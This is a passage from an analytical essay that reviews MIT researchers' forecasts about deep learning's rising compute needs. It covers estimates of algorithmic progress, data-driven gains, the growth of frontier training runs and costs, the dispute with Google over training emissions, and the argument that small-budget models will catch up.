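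Loss is the error measure used in training, and 1.9 is its assumed minimum. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. An LSTM needs about six times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOPs. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies that factor by about 2.4, and the fitted curves put it at more than 3,000 for a transformer trained with 10²² FLOPs.

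The other improvement, Chinchilla rebalancing, is named after a DeepMind language model. It changes how developers divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of it to make the model larger. With 100 times the computation, their recipe calls for 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 recipe increases both about tenfold. With large amounts of computation, the older recipe produces models that are too big for their training text, and the waste grows as computation increases.

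For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the group estimates the total saving since 2012 as follows:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The group attributes 88% of the total gain to the two scale-dependent improvements. Because gains multiply, this percentage is a share of the total's logarithm. The two improvements together give a factor of 1,309, whose logarithm is 88% of the logarithm of the total, 3,360. The paper's abstract still gives 6,930, the total from an earlier version.

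The split between the two improvements is somewhat artificial. The group trained its transformers with plenty of text for their size and used DeepMind's published formula, rather than training runs, to calculate how much worse Kaplan's older recipe would have been. Rebalancing also reversed advice only two years old, so it is odd to count it as progress since 2012. The combined factor of 1,309 does not depend on the split.

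### What happens if computing stops growing

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few changes that saved more computing as developers scaled up. Better algorithms might have cut the computing needed by a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOPs only 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have provided. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from the earlier version of the paper. The saving from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if computation grows as it actually did, but 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. In the second case, the computing needed halves about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and nearly all of the progress comes from the introduction of the transformer.

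The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods, including using only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A fast rate of algorithmic progress since 2012 therefore does not mean that developers are still finding better methods.

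Thompson's team hoped that better algorithms could make up for the rising cost of computing. But algorithms whose benefits grow with scale are a poor substitute for computing power, because their savings slow down when computing power stops growing. They are also harder to find without a lot of computing power, since an improvement that is large at scale may look minor in a small test.

### Limits of the evidence

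The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 30 million parameters each. No LSTM run reached 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 2023 estimate extends the LSTM curve by a factor of more than 100,000. In a review, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, and the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the older estimate of 22,000, so the experiments don't establish that it was too high. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two.

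The evidence that some improvements depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. The gap between LSTMs and transformers widens within the range that the group tested, without extrapolation. Forethought argues that the group may have understated the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with computation, though their estimates of its size differ.

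Ho points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, so scale cannot explain all progress. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Better data as algorithmic progress

Studies that measure how much less computation a newer model needs usually count better training data as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of this progress. According to Ho's review, part of Millidge's case is that developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

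Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Each training run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected the effect of data in their experiments because they trained all their models on the same dataset.

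Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but changing both saved about 15-fold over six years (1.57 times a year), less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate savings. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and need more text than strict filtering leaves. This makes their result, which is good evidence about small models, less reliable for the largest ones.

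Some savings from data also move computation elsewhere. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. By contrast, when a model is designed by automated search, the MIT catalog adds the search's computation to the final model's. If distillation were counted the same way, it would save much less for a developer who trains both models.

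### Do the older rates still apply?

Estimates that include more recent language models are mostly higher. Ho's review lists three 2025 studies with central values of 3, 6 and 16 times a year. His own best guess is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the older figures, his estimate is meant to include post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The review also cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computation on some benchmarks. Developers publish little about how much computation post-training takes, so these numbers are much less certain than the ImageNet measurements.

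*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, compares three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Two are for the computation needed to train a model, and the third is for the computation needed to use one. The post attributes most of the improvement in the third to distillation, so the similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence of how fast training methods improve.

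The older studies also cover a period when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems now do part of it, which could make progress faster than the historical rates. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that data would be a natural area for faster progress, because automated researchers could train models on different datasets and keep what works. Improvements that help only at large scale would be harder for them to find, since testing those takes large training runs. Ho expects this need for computing to constrain automated research strongly, but not enough to rule out a rapid acceleration.

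## Did the predicted limits arrive, and who relied on the prediction?

Thompson's team warned in 2020, and again in 2022, that deep learning would soon need more computing power than anyone could afford. The need for computing power did grow sharply, but a few companies paid to meet it. By 2025 developers were training language models with more computation than the team had projected would be needed to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet. Researchers also found more efficient methods, mostly within deep learning, but the largest training runs kept growing.

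### The projections

For the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the team extended its fitted curves to error rates that no model had reached. The best ImageNet model at the time, CoCa, had an error rate of 9%, which the power law puts at about 10²³ FLOPs. With the exponent of 10.8 from the hardware-burden data, the extra computation for a 5% error rate is

(9 / 5)^10.8 ≈ 570

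The team gives 567, presumably from a less rounded exponent. Multiplying by 10²³ gives 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or about 10²⁶. The exponent from the network-operations data, 12.1, would have given a factor of about 1,200.

| Benchmark | Error rate | FLOPs, power law | Cost, power law | FLOPs, exponential | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9% (best in 2022) | 10²³ | $10⁶ | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ |
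| ImageNet | 5% | 10²⁶ | $10⁹ | 10³⁰ | $10¹⁴ |
| ImageNet | 1% | 10³³ | $10¹⁶ | 10⁹² | $10⁷⁵ |
| MS COCO | 10% | 10³¹ | $10¹⁴ | 10⁴⁹ | $10³² |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 1% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | 10⁸⁸ | $10⁷¹ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 1% | 10⁵⁰ | $10³³ | 10¹²⁰ | $10¹⁰³ |

The costs assume 2022 prices for the V100, an NVIDIA processor from 2017. Reaching a 1% error rate on ImageNet would cost 10¹⁶ dollars under the power law, roughly 100 times what the world economy produces in a year.

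Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They wrote that the costs would be "prohibitive" and that the projections show how much more efficiency is needed. For a developer to reach 5% without spending more than in 2022, better hardware and algorithms would together have to provide the factor of 567. That figure understates the task, because some of the gains attributed to computing in the fit came from better methods. With the team's year-adjusted exponent of 15.5, a developer limited to the methods of 2022 would need about 9,000 times the computation.

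### The magazine version

Most readers saw the larger estimates in an *IEEE Spectrum* article. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) estimated that reaching a 5% error rate would take 10²⁸ FLOPs and cost $100 billion, and that training the model would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. A year later, the team's table gave figures 100 times lower for both computation and cost, partly because the starting point had improved from a best error rate of 11.5% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

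The estimated cost of reaching a 1% error rate fell even further, to 10¹⁶ dollars in 2022. Synced (2020), a technology news site, had reported a figure of more than $100 quintillion (10²⁰ dollars) from the first version of the paper. The accompanying estimate of carbon emissions was 100 quintillion pounds, about nine times the weight of the Earth's atmosphere. Numbers like these cannot be literal forecasts, and a change of four orders of magnitude in two years shows that they are very imprecise.

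In *IEEE Spectrum*, the team asked whether it was reasonable to extrapolate so far and answered "Yes and no." It would be unreasonable to assume that researchers would follow the curve to the end, and the team expected them to find cheaper methods or give up on the problem instead. The team still thought extrapolating was worthwhile because it showed the size of the challenge, and it gave examples of developers whose choices had already been limited by cost. OpenAI left a known mistake in GPT-3, a language model that cost more than $4 million to train, because retraining it was too expensive. A European supermarket chain dropped a system that was much better at predicting sales because it cost too much to train and run.

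### Was 5% a meaningful target?

One chart in the *IEEE Spectrum* article extended the trend in ImageNet error over time and reached 5% in 2025. It is unclear whether any model has met that target, which probably doesn't measure much. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to compare models, are wrong. A model that recognized every object correctly would therefore have a measured error rate of about 6%. To reach 5%, and certainly 1%, a model would have to reproduce some of the labelers' mistakes.

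Controlled experiments also point to a floor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, quote a formula that other researchers fitted to one family of image models, where C is computation:

error = 0.09 + 0.26 / (C + 0.01)^0.35

As C grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off at 9%. The formula describes only one design and one source of training data, and CoCa had already reached 9% in 2022, so other models may be able to go lower. If the limit did hold for all image models, no amount of computing would bring the error down to 5%, and the projections of 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOPs would both be too low.

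### The largest training runs

The MIT dataset left out generative language models, on which developers went on to spend the most. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows 567-fold in about four years. The first model Epoch AI recorded above 10²⁶ FLOPs was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest run in Epoch's 2026 summary is Grok 4, also from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, five times the compute that the power law projected for a 5% error rate on ImageNet.

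These are outside estimates of varying quality. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Newer models may well have used more compute than Grok 4, but their developers rarely publish how much they used.

At the prices in the MIT table, training Grok 4 would have cost about $5 billion. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Newer chips account for some of the difference. The rest is probably because Thompson's team used the price of renting processors, while Poleg's figures spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life and assign each run its share.

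The final run is also only part of what a developer pays for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Data centers cost even more. Amazon built one of the largest AI data centers, which Anthropic uses, at New Carlisle, Indiana. It has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion. That is a third of the sum that the *IEEE Spectrum* article offered as evidence that the trend could not last. It is not the price of one model, however, because a data center can train many models and also serve customers.

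### Did computing become unaffordable?

The team correctly predicted that computing needs would soar, but its prediction that they would soon become unaffordable was wrong for language models, at least up to 10²⁶ FLOPs. The team had estimated the cost of a better score on one test, and few customers would pay a billion dollars for a slightly better image classifier. A language model can do many jobs without separate training for each, so its developer can recover the cost from many kinds of customers. The team may well have been right about affordability for narrow uses like the supermarket's.

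Very few companies can afford large-scale deep learning. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Training runs have not yet reached the higher projections. The exponential projection for the 5% target, 10³⁰ FLOPs, is 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Developers would reach it in under five years if computation kept growing fivefold a year, but part of that growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to training time, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical. It expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to sustain the same growth.

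### Did research turn to other methods?

Third, the team predicted that rising costs would force researchers either to make deep learning much more efficient or to move to other methods. In *IEEE Spectrum*, the team suggested that without a breakthrough, the field would probably go back to relying on experts to specify what a system should learn. The 2022 version mentions systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, and others that derive physical laws from data.

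Most of the field stayed with deep learning and made it cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The team had asked for such efficiency gains and expected them to relieve the pressure on computing budgets, but developers combined better methods with ever larger training runs.

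OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large language model, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Around the same time, developers partly changed direction by putting more computation into models that reason at length before they answer. This moved some of the computing from training to use, but developers still depended on it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, needs exponentially more computation for steady gains in accuracy, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the computation of the model before. These are diminishing returns of the kind Thompson's team described, but customers found the improvements valuable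 enough to pay for.

### The dispute over carbon

The most detailed criticism of the environmental forecast came from Google. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) begin *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* by quoting the *IEEE Spectrum* article's $100 billion figure and its comparison with New York City. In the version published that July, they name Thompson's team and object that it extrapolated from another group's faulty estimates.

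Those estimates come from a 2019 study at the University of Massachusetts, which estimated that the automated search that produced Google's Evolved Transformer emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Google's figure was 3.2 tons, 88 times less. The Massachusetts researchers had assumed that the search tested full-size models, but it used a small stand-in task, so their estimate of the computation was 18.7 times too high. They had also assumed older processors in an average data center, which multiplied the error by about five.

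Patterson's team found a second mistake in papers that relied on the study, including the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. These papers confused the one-time search with training the model. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 processor-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

In 2022, the MIT team kept its figure of more than 2 million GPU hours because it counts the search as part of training. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the search shouldn't be counted, but it doesn't address Google's account of how it ran the search. If that account is right, the figure is far too high even with the search included.

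The mistake matters less for the ImageNet projections, because Evolved Transformer is a translation model and played no part in the ImageNet fit. For the *IEEE Spectrum* article, the MIT team used the Massachusetts study to convert computation into dollars and carbon. Only the factor of five should affect that conversion, and the team's own revision a year later was 20 times larger. In 2022 the team also switched to newer carbon data. Gabriel Manso, a team member, later gave an updated comparison to the Computing Community Consortium (2024), a US organization that helps set priorities for computing research. It matched New York City's monthly emissions to a 3% error rate instead of 5%. This fits the 2022 power law, in which going from 5% to 3% takes about 250 times the computation.

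Patterson and colleagues had a broader objection, which was that nobody should project emissions with today's hardware and methods. They compared the original Transformer, trained in 2017 on a standard GPU in an average data center, with a 2021 model of the same quality. Emissions fell 747-fold:

4.2 (better model) × 13.7 (better chips) × 1.4 (more efficient building) × 9 (cleaner electricity) ≈ 747

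The factors here are rounded. The team also reported that machine learning made up 10% to 15% of Google's energy use during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, with no upward trend. From this they predicted that if the whole field adopted the same practices, total emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030.

The comparison of the two Transformers shows how quickly the resources needed to match an old model fall. Thompson's team studied the resources needed to build the best new model, which can increase even as any given result takes fewer. Google's data also covers new models, but a constant share of the company's growing energy use is still an increase, and outsiders can't check the figures.

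Later studies give little support to the predicted plateau. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models over nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within each task, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that total impacts had grown despite efforts to reduce them. It also counts the impacts of manufacturing hardware, which Patterson's team left out. Replacing chips often saves electricity but increases the carbon emitted and metals used in manufacturing.

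The size of new data centers also shows that energy use has not leveled off. The one at New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Running at that level all year, it would use 9.6 terawatt-hours, about four times what all of Google's machine learning used in 2020 if machine learning made up 15% of the company's energy use. Cleaner electricity could still bring emissions down, and the forecast has until 2030 to come true.

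### Who used the work

The press was the largest audience for the forecast. Discover's *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning Are Closer Than You Think* said in July 2020 that environmental damage would make even small advances unfeasible. VentureBeat also covered the first version. In MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, Thompson called the trend "unsustainable." The *IEEE Spectrum* article prompted a second round of coverage in late 2021. On AIhub (2021), a site that connects AI researchers with the public, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and three other researchers discussed whether returns were diminishing. Much of this coverage led with the extreme projected costs, which were the least certain part of the research.

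Other researchers mostly used the data rather than the projections. Sevilla and colleagues drew on the data for their history of training compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet dataset to measure algorithmic progress.

There is less evidence that policymakers relied on the work. Manso's 2024 talk with the Computing Community Consortium is the clearest example of the forecast reaching a policy audience. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a report on how much longer computing power could drive AI progress. Thompson's team cites it as a related study that combines many kinds of tasks, whereas the MIT paper looks at one benchmark at a time. The citation suggests parallel work and isn't evidence that the center used the MIT forecast.

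### What the group argues now

Thompson's group still believes in diminishing returns but has changed the conclusion it draws from them. In 2021 it warned that progress would become too expensive. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues argued that the biggest spenders would eventually gain little from their extra spending, so "meek" models built on small budgets would catch up.

They imagine a developer who spends $1,000 on every model, forever. Better chips give this developer 1.4 times as much computation each year and better algorithms 2.8 times, for a combined factor of 3.9. A leading company gets the same benefits and also increases its spending 3.6-fold each year. Both follow one scaling law for training loss:

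loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × computation^(−0.155)

If the budgets start out equal, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. After ten years, the leading company spends over $300 million per model and is ahead by only 0.09. After 20 years, the gap is about 0.01, because both models are close to the minimum loss of 1.7.

The evidence for this is mixed so far. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have moved closer to the overall leaders on the MMLU-Pro test. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap was constant or growing. The argument also assumes that small developers benefit fully from better algorithms. The group's later experiments suggest that much of the benefit appears only at large scale. If so, a developer with $1,000 would fall further behind than the formula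 implies.

The choice of measure is an even bigger problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson and Gundlach also worked on, proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. If performance grows faster than that, the leader stays ahead permanently.

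The same gain in accuracy can matter little for one use and a lot for another. Suppose a small model gets 99% of answers right and a large one gets 99.9%. The difference is less than one percentage point, but the small model makes ten times as many mistakes. The two may be nearly interchangeable for someone checking short pieces of code. But someone who wants an AI system to work alone for as long as possible would notice a large difference, because each mistake can ruin a long task.

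The team measured performance in the original ImageNet study as one divided by the error. This measure has no inherent upper limit, and it grew as a power of computation. By the 2026 criterion, a company that keeps outspending its rivals would stay ahead on this measure as long as the power law holds. If the error has a floor, as the formula for image models suggests, the measure has an upper limit and smaller developers eventually catch up.
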